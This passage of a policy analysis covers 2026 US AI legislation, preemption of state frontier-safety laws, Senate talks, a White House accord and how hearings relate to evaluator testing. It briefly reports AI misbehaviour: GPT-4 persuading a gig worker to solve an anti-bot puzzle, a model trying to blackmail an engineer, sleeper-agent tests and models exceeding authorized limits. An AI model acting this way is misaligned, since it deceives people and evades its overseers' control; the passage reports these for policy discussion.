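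*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, presented the draft as a way to raise the best state rules to "nationwide standards". According to Roll Call, the document also said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", though the bill itself did not distinguish this from preemption. Reporters also struggled with this distinction, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said the draft would not override a group of state laws that apparently included Illinois's.

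Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum standard for state legislation into a federal maximum. His group bought advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but said a national law should protect people at least as much as it preempts state law.

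#### The FRONTIER Act's version

The July bill replaced the broad category of "development" with three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The change won over several critics. *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, quotes Charlie Bullock, who called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he thought passing it would be hard. Americans for Responsible Innovation agreed that the bill was an improvement but still objected to preemption.

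A close reading of the text on LegiScan suggests that preemption had become narrower in some respects and broader in others:

- The three-year limit is gone. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still described the bill as preempting state laws for three years, but the preemption section has no end date.
- States could not impose "new substantive obligations". California could argue that SB 53's duties are old ones, since they were already in force. A developer could answer that "new" means anything beyond the federal duties.
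- The section protects every AI developer, including those too small for the federal rules. A state that wanted a safety disclosure from the maker of a small but dangerous biological model could not require one, and the federal law would not require one either.
- SB 53's whistleblower protection seems to fall outside the three subjects and would probably survive. So would a limit on the pace of research like the one in California's SB 27, but a state license for new models probably would not.

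The bill's timing is its easiest fault to fix. The bill would preempt state laws as soon as it was enacted but give developers a year to publish their federal frameworks, so nobody could enforce a framework rule in the meantime. AVERI, the auditing institute, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready.

#### The case for one standard

A developer sells the same model in every state, so each state law effectively applies to the whole country. A legislature elected only by Californians can set terms for a company in Texas. Sending descriptions of a model's dangers to many state offices also gives thieves more places to steal them from. Jay Obernolte's office quotes Rep. Scott Peters (D-Calif.) calling the alternative to federal action a "fifty-state patchwork".

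A patchwork of state laws would take a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. If each state's rules cost a developer $2 million a year in lawyers and paperwork, complying with 50 sets of rules would cost $100 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 20% for one that takes in $500 million. But only three states have passed frontier safety laws, which would cost the smaller company $6 million, or 1.2% of its revenue, and the three laws resemble each other. CSIS finds that state bills have grown more alike as legislators borrowed from one another, so the patchwork is much less of a problem in frontier safety than in AI law generally, where states have introduced hundreds of bills.

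#### The case for keeping state laws

Opponents of preemption point out that no federal law yet binds frontier developers. They argue that if Congress overrides state laws in exchange for duties that are weak, or that an underfunded agency never enforces, the public loses the only binding rules it has. They also argue that states can correct mistakes sooner. California had a law in force 15 months after a veto, while Congress has been discussing frontier models since 2023.

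Disputes over preemption have stopped popular bills before. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. The bill never reached the floor, partly because Speaker Nancy Pelosi would not support weakening California's stronger protections. The FRONTIER Act is now before the same committee.

Both sides could accept a law that removes duplicate paperwork without removing protection. SB 53 already lets state officials accept a federal incident report in place of California's if the federal rules are at least as strict. Congress could extend this approach to safety frameworks and audits, and let states enforce any stricter rules they have. Companies would still face some differences between states, but they could stop writing the same report more than once.

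### The Senate talks of September 2026

The alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic gave a Senate bill its best chance of the year. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that Sens. Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune might introduce the bill within a week, and that sources considered it the only one with a chance before 2027. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to choose "meaningful action over policy perfection" while the opportunity lasted.

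The next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Sen. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations. She had publicly opposed a light-touch law, as well as overriding the states if the federal standard was too weak. Under the negotiators' outline, companies could have gone to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model. But the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests, according to Stan. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models.

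Republican leaders were not pressing for a vote either. On September 14 President Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax". Speaker Mike Johnson said the next day that companies "can self-police". Thune wondered whether the bill would get "any traction", and his deputy, Sen. John Barrasso, didn't expect a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that their party's policy lunch that day barely touched on AI regulation.

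By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the committee could no longer take up a bill before the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he said.

Senator Ted Cruz objected to the AI Safety Board bill, which includes a 45-day review before release. One objection can block a bill that senators are trying to pass by unanimous consent, without debate or a recorded vote. Supporters could still have taken the bill through a committee, but Cruz chairs the one that handles most technology bills.

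### The White House accord

Also on September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the accord is not only about superhuman machines. The accord is voluntary, and its first deadline, for the six companies' outside auditors, is December 31.

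| | Voluntary commitments | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Companies that choose to sign | Every developer above the threshold |
| Enforcement | Reputation and official pressure | Fines and court orders |
| Speed | 93 days from signing the accord to the auditor deadline | 94 days from signing SB 53 to its start date |

A statute can take effect as fast as a promise once politicians have agreed on it, but reaching agreement takes much longer. Almost 23 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 came into force. The European Commission proposed the AI Act more than five years before it could enforce the rules on general-purpose models. An accord avoids most of that delay because only the White House and the companies have to agree, but they can also drop it.

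Voluntary commitments have some value. Under a 2024 agreement reached in Seoul, 20 companies promised not to release models whose risks they couldn't reduce to an acceptable level. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos to a group of vetted organizations, which was consistent with that promise. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled this decision, and that another company might have chosen differently. The government's later use of export controls shows that officials did have some power.

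The record of other companies is weaker. A tracker of the Seoul promises, cited by CSIS, gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. A 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute found that three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber attacks. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its grades may be harsh, but it is easy to check whether a company has published such tests. If a company breaks a public promise, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to sue it for deceiving customers, but not if the company never signed.

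### After the November election

The three proposals of late autumn are stronger than anything Congress considered in the summer, and none would override a stricter state law. Trahan published the revised FRONTIER Act 16 days after an election that will give Democrats control of both chambers in January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Trahan's July bill needed Republican support to get out of committee. A bill for the next Congress can start closer to what her own party wants, which may be why Obernolte has not joined it.

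When this Congress ends on January 3, sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills, and the committees will have new chairs. Cantwell, whose objections were a concern in the September talks, is in line to lead Senate Commerce, where she would decide which AI bills get a hearing.

Democrats still won't be able to pass a law alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump opposes new restrictions on AI companies and wants a single national standard, so preempting state laws is the most valuable thing Democrats can offer him. He would have little reason to sign a bill that leaves every stricter state law in place. Smith and two co-authors expect the state patchwork to outlast the election but think it could also bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

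### What passes and what falls

| Feature | Enacted | Dropped or vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | California, New York, Illinois, EU code | SB 1047 |
| Incident reports | California, New York, Illinois, EU | SB 1047 |
| Whistleblower protection | California, Illinois, EU | SB 1047, RAISE |
| Compulsory outside audit or evaluation | Illinois; EU code, with exceptions | SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE |
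| Coverage of small or distilled models | EU, by designation | SB 53, RAISE |
| Duty to hold back a dangerous model | No American state | SB 1047, RAISE |
| Shutdown capability | Nowhere | SB 1047 |
| Duties for computing providers | Nowhere | SB 1047 |

CSIS mostly attributes this pattern to industry opposition. The features that passed resemble what large developers already did, while those that failed would have cost more or allowed someone to stop a release. This explanation fits California and New York well, but it fits Illinois less well, where legislators passed an audit requirement in 2026. It also doesn't fully explain why the Senate talks failed while OpenAI was publicly asking for a law. A company can call for legislation in general and privately oppose each strong provision, but the senators themselves were divided over testing and state laws.

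CSIS also suggests a "lock-in effect", in which SB 53 became the version that other states found safe to copy. The best evidence is New York's RAISE Act, which was stricter before SB 53 became law and was amended to be much closer to it afterward. But Hochul was also negotiating under pressure from companies, and in the same month Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so any of these could have produced the same amendments. Illinois legislators adopted California's casualty threshold but still added audits, which helps a little to distinguish these explanations and suggests that states copy definitions more readily than limits on what a law requires.

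A third possibility is that the dropped features were bad policy, too prescriptive for a young technology. If that were the main reason they were dropped, they should return only when someone has found a better way to implement them. But the shutdown requirement came back in July 2026 more out of fear than because of any engineering progress. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack days earlier, and nobody had solved the problem of stolen or published copies.

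Some bills fail more because many people can block them than because of what they contain. Both chambers approved SB 1047, including its shutdown requirement, but the governor vetoed it. One senator's objection stopped the AI Safety Board bill. Sponsors who expect to be blocked remove the provisions most likely to provoke objections, which usually leaves only disclosure requirements. The next Congress will test this explanation, because Democrats will control the committees and the floor while Trump keeps the veto. If strong evaluation bills pass both chambers and Trump vetoes them, the veto was probably the obstacle. If they stall again under Democratic chairs, industry opposition or doubts about the policies will look more important.

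## How hearings change what evaluators test

A bill that dies in committee can still affect AI testing, because developers and testing bodies notice what legislators ask about. But evaluators were already testing for most of the gravest dangers before those dangers came up at a prominent hearing, so legislators did not set the agenda for those tests. Legislators have had more influence over what companies must disclose and which dangers developers must cover in their paperwork.

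### Four routes of influence

Funding and legal mandates are the most direct way to change what evaluators test, but presidents and ministers have used them more than legislatures have. The British government committed £100 million in April 2023 to the taskforce that became UK AISI. The Biden administration announced the institute that became CAISI that November, and Congress gave it up to $10 million the following March. California's legislature has since passed two laws, which LaCasse reports Newsom signed in 2026. SB 813 has a state agency designate independent verification organizations to assess new frontier models by January 2028, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029. Both laws deal mainly with who may do the work, so evaluators may keep much of their freedom to choose which tests they run.

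Requests for information take less effort than hearings. Committees send letters to companies, and agencies invite public comments before they write rules. The answers can reveal that nobody is measuring something important, but officials don't have to act on them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

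A member can also draw a public commitment from a witness. At a House hearing in June 2025, Rep. Neal Dunn (R-Fla.) asked Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, about "sleeper agents", models with hidden behavior that appears only later. Clark said testing for this would probably take about a month, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. A committee could turn such an estimate into a commitment by asking in writing for the results by a certain date.

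Finally, developers prepare for rules they expect. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers its main safety framework tracked. Three months later, the European code of practice listed harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's governance framework now covers it. This is one of the clearer signs that lawmakers changed what a developer assesses, but the pressure came from a legal duty backed by fines rather than from a hearing.

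### Testimony, tests and bills in order

The table gives the earliest clear example of each step for general-purpose models. An obscure predecessor could change some of the dates.

| Danger | Prominent testimony | Published test | Testing by a public body | Bill that names it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Dario Amodei, Senate, July 25, 2023 | OpenAI's report on GPT-4, March 2023 | UK AISI, results in May 2024 | Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, July 2023 |
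| Cyberattack | Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Senate, May 2022 | OpenAI's report on GPT-4, March 2023 | UK AISI, results in May 2024 | SB 1047 (California), February 2024 |
| Loss of control | Sam Altman, Senate, May 16, 2023 | METR's predecessor, in the GPT-4 report, March 2023 | UK AISI, results in May 2024 | SB 1047 (California), February 2024 |
| Automated AI research | House hearing on competition with China, June 2025 | Stanford's MLAgentBench, October 2023 | US and UK institutes, November 2024 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 |

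#### Biological weapons

Amodei testified after both the first test and the bill's announcement. Outside experts had probed GPT-4 for help with weapons before OpenAI released it, and Sens. Ed Markey (D-Mass.) and Ted Budd (R-N.C.) had announced the bill a week before he spoke.

Amodei's warning probably didn't lead to the test results that UK AISI published ten months later. The British taskforce already had funding and a chair when he testified, and four days before the hearing, seven developers had promised the White House that they would test their models for biological and cyber risks. The testimony may still have made senators take the subject more seriously.

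#### Cyberattack

Cyberattack is the exception, since Horvitz warned senators about AI-driven attacks ten months before OpenAI published its tests of GPT-4. But security researchers had already been automating attacks for years. In 2016 the Pentagon's research agency ran a public contest in which computers found and patched flaws in each other's software. OpenAI also had its own reasons to test a model that could write code.

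#### Loss of control

In this case, Altman seems to have based his proposal on an existing test. He suggested that Congress have a licensing agency check whether a model could copy itself and escape. OpenAI had already allowed the organization that became METR to run a similar test on GPT-4, checking whether it could acquire money and computers and make copies of itself. The model couldn't do this on its own, although with some human help it persuaded a gig worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website.

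#### Automated AI research

Legislators were furthest behind evaluators on whether AI systems can do AI research. Stanford researchers published a set of machine-learning experiments for AI agents to run 20 months before the June 2025 hearing. Seven months before the hearing, the American and British institutes had tested whether Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could improve other models. At the hearing, Rep. Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) said that AI systems would soon be able to conduct their own research and development. Dunn's questions came directly from Anthropic's published experiments, including one in which a model tried to blackmail an engineer.

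Witnesses have since used hearings on other subjects to ask for more measurement. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, given at an April 2026 hearing on Chinese theft of American technology, Toner (2026) added what she called an aside, asking for developers to share their test results and data on how far AI was automating their research. She had adapted the statement from one submitted to a House subcommittee in May 2025, so the subject may have reached Congress slightly before the June hearing.

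#### Other explanations

The Bletchley summit could explain part of this order. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration there that named cybersecurity, biotechnology and problems of human control. The summit came after the first tests of all three dangers and before UK AISI's first results, so it fits the timing of public testing at least as well as any Senate hearing. The first safety policies from Anthropic (September 2023) and OpenAI (December 2023) also fit. Both committed the companies to testing at set levels of ability.

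Incidents have lately prompted action faster than hearings or evaluations have, as the kill switch bill and UK AISI's stricter rules on internet access show. The order of events can rule out some causes but can't prove that any one was responsible. Evaluators could provide better evidence by publishing their reasons for adding each new test.

### Inquiries as requests for measurement

#### The House Democrats' letters

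On August 10, 2026, Rep. Greg Casar (D-Texas) sent three letters about the summer's security incidents. One asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. MLex's *AI CEOs should testify before Congress about security risks, House Democrats say* (2026) reported 19 signers. Only Johnson could make such a hearing happen, as The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* pointed out, and he thought companies could police themselves.

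The letter to OpenAI, which the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) published with 29 signatures, had more to do with testing. In its 23 questions, the members asked how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had gone outside its authorized limits. They wanted the total divided among training, evaluation and internal use, and asked how many cases OpenAI had disclosed. To answer properly, a company would need to keep a running count and define violations consistently.

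In Question 22, the members said that OpenAI had promised to develop measurements of long-range autonomy, a model's ability to work alone for long periods, but acknowledged almost a year later, in February 2026, that it still had no robust evaluations for this. That same month, they said, OpenAI released a model that it rated as high-risk for cybersecurity without certain safeguards against misaligned behavior, on the grounds that the model lacked long-range autonomy. If that account is right, OpenAI relied on the absence of an ability it could not yet measure well. The members could ask such a strong question only because OpenAI had published both the promise and the admission.

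OpenAI replied on August 31, a week late. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Greg Casar called the response insufficient, mainly because the company had not released its logs. The logs may contain private data or details useful to attackers, so it is reasonable not to publish them all, but a committee could still read them in confidence. Anthropic also replied, and Casar's office found neither company transparent enough.

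The members may soon have subpoena power. Before the election, House Democrats were preparing a select committee on AI that would have it, according to LaCasse. Reps. Bill Foster and Ted Lieu led the effort, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was reportedly open to it. Democrats on committees that already oversee AI might object to losing part of that work.

#### Hawley's 16 questions

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI in September asking for answers to 16 questions by October 1, along with documents about the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's internal policies. He called the company's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that it had redacted important details from its report. OpenAI was more likely to take the request seriously because Hawley chaired a subcommittee as a member of the majority party.

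The deadline for OpenAI's answers fell the day after Hawley's September 30 hearing, so senators may have questioned the witnesses without having those answers. An earlier deadline would have let METR's and Apollo's witnesses comment on them. Hawley also gave the inquiry a very wide scope. CyberScoop reported that it would cover both the attack and "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products". Documents can show what OpenAI's staff knew in July, but not whether AI poses an existential risk.

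Other members were asking about the same events. Ogles (2026), the Republican chair of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, had written on July 31 about the security of testing environments, and ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) described the senators' separate queries. OpenAI therefore received at least four sets of questions in about six weeks. If the committees agreed on one list of questions and sent it to every frontier developer each year, they could compare companies and see changes over time.

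#### Cantwell and the national laboratories

Sen. Maria Cantwell raised the testing of frontier models at a hearing on telecommunications networks on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. She asked Asad Ramzanali, a technology policy specialist at Vanderbilt University, what the government should do. He answered that it already employed biologists and nuclear weapons experts at the national laboratories and should use them to test models before release. She then asked whether people should not be afraid to involve national security agencies, and he replied, "That's exactly right," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, *Sen. Cantwell Q&A* (2026).

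Cantwell had favored this approach for years before the hearing. A bill she introduced with other senators in April 2024 would have set up AI testbeds with the national laboratories. The committee's account of the hearing, *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, put her view in the headline and cited Ramzanali's answers in support. The hearing helped her build a public case, which she turned into a framework in October.

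Ramzanali wanted officials to examine each step in making a pathogen as well as the model, which would change the tests themselves. A person who wants to make a pathogen also needs biological materials and perhaps a cloud laboratory, which runs experiments for remote customers. An evaluator could measure whether a model gives dangerous instructions and still not know whether a laboratory would carry them out. Testing the laboratories' screening might reduce the danger more cheaply than questioning the model again.

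#### A British inquiry

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee examined UK AISI's access to models in its inquiry into the governance of AI. At Bletchley, leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models. In its final report in May 2024, the committee said it was concerned by suggestions that AISI had been unable to test some models before release. It recommended that the next government name any developer that had refused access and publish the developer's reasons.

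The committee had correctly identified a weakness in AISI's position, which was that it couldn't test what companies didn't supply. But the committee's recommendation relied on embarrassing companies, and access remained voluntary. More than two years later, Anthropic could still decline to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release.

### Research on witnesses and industry influence

The share of AI testimony that comes from industry depends on who counts as industry. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed about 15 hours of testimony from 21 people at six Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearings in 2023 and 2024. Leach writes that industry supplied ten of 16 participants, but this doesn't match the paper's witness list, which labels eight of the 21 only as technology industry. Adding academics with industry ties and former employees raises the number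 to 13, but this larger group includes William Saunders, who came to criticize OpenAI.

Leach coded the testimony by theme and found three recurring ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that America must lead. Senators tended to repeat the first idea without the witnesses' qualifications. For example, Altman said current systems could not yet cure cancer or address climate change, but Sen. Richard Blumenthal later listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses".

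This is useful evidence that a claim can become stronger as it passes from a witness to a legislator. But Leach goes too far in writing that neither man would consider regulation to slow development or limit the companies' power, since both had proposed licensing in 2023. The six hearings also came from one subcommittee, so they may not represent Congress as a whole.

Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), a broader study of 28 AI hearings that year, found that members began the year discussing a new federal agency and ended it discussing specific harms in particular sectors. Chamber of Progress represents technology companies, many of which would prefer sector rules to a new regulator, so another team should repeat the analysis before anyone relies on it.

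#### How companies exert influence

Researchers who study industry influence usually look beyond hearings. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself. Of the 17, 15 mentioned agenda-setting, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, 10 mentioned influence over academic research, and 9 mentioned control of information. These counts reflect the experts' concerns and don't measure how often each practice changes a policy. The interviews predate most of the laws and incidents of the past two years.

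Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture and identified 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public discussion and avoiding existing law or interpreting it in disputed ways. They said that their study was descriptive and did not measure how much capture occurs. News stories are a poor sample for estimating that because journalists write about conflict and scandal.

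Companies also have an advantage because they know more. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognize their own ignorance look for expertise, and that the large technology companies supplying it have their own interests. Tran and colleagues tested part of this concern using 2,664 public comments submitted to federal agencies in 40 AI proceedings. Businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

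That result counts against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with technical material, at least in written comments. But a company may not need footnotes if officials already trust it, or if its lobbyists can explain the evidence in a meeting. The sample also leaves out most ordinary people, because it excludes 10,452 short comments, about 80% of which came from individuals. None of these studies traces a change in an evaluator's tests to a hearing, so they are better evidence of who has the opportunity to set the agenda than of who succeeds.

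### Neglected subjects

Leach argues that in the Senate hearings, promises of future benefits displaced discussion of present harms such as scams against older people and environmental damage from data centers. In February 2024, a House of Lords committee made the related complaint that the British government had focused too narrowly on the most serious safety risks.

Congress as a whole has not ignored everyday harms. In 2019, the House Science Committee heard about bias and the changing nature of work, as COSSA's *House Science Committee Hosts Hearing on Societal and Ethical Implications* records. One of the witnesses was Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, who faced questions about blackmail and sleeper agents six years later. More recently:

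- Hawley demanded documents from technology companies in September 2025 about chatbots that might harm children.
- At a House roundtable in April 2026, members asked about sexual deepfakes and about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026).
- In June 2026 the AI Now Institute (2026), a research group critical of the industry, warned the Senate Banking Committee about risks to the economy.

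The one federal AI law on Steptoe's list, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, also deals with an everyday harm. Such harms are more neglected in evaluation. CAISI's task force and most frontier-model bills concentrate on the most serious dangers. UK AISI has a wider program, including research on political persuasion and emotional reliance on chatbots.

Frequent harms are often easier to measure than catastrophes. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 10,000, an evaluator who samples 50,000 conversations can expect to find about five cases. At 100 million conversations a day, the same rate means 10,000 cases daily. No sample of ordinary conversations could give a comparable estimate of the chance of a pandemic. A legislature could therefore require measurements of frequent harms now, with a separate budget so that the work doesn't take specialists away from cyber or biological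 tests.

### Does attention to catastrophe serve developers?

Some critics think that AI companies benefit when legislators concentrate on extreme dangers. In their view, the warnings advertise a powerful product, and hearings about the future leave less time for copyright, labor or privacy, where the companies could face costs today. If safety is a highly technical subject, legislators may also leave the standards to the people who build the models. Tran and colleagues summarize research by Yew and Judge, who argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight toward voluntary standards that favor AI firms.

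The evidence on what companies say gives this argument only limited support. The three justifications that Birhane and colleagues found most often were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape, and that the national interest requires a lighter touch. Fear of catastrophe was not among them. The industry witnesses at the Senate's "Less Hype, More Help" hearing in March 2026 also avoided doomsday scenarios. Companies that wanted legislators to focus on catastrophe would also have been unlikely to oppose SB 1047, a bill written to prevent one.

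Many of the people warning about catastrophe don't work for developers either. Sen. Bernie Sanders scheduled a private briefing for senators on September 16, 2026, with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* contrasted this with the Senate's 2023 AI forums, where executives said what rules they could accept. None of the three speakers had an AI model to sell, but the article's description of them as having no direct stake in how the rules are written is too generous to Tegmark, whose institute lobbies for strict rules.

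The critics are more persuasive about the remedies that companies propose. In the week before that briefing, according to The Next Web, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules built around requirements it said it already met, while a political fund backed by its president spent money to oppose state regulation. Two years earlier, an expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues had described this strategy, in which a large company gets its existing practices written into law to raise its competitors' costs without raising its own. Another interviewee doubted that such rules would keep anyone out of a market where a training run can cost a billion dollars.

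A company can describe a real danger and still propose a rule that serves its own interests. Even if senators haven't settled the debate about catastrophic risk, they can examine the rule by asking the company which of the proposed tests it doesn't already run.
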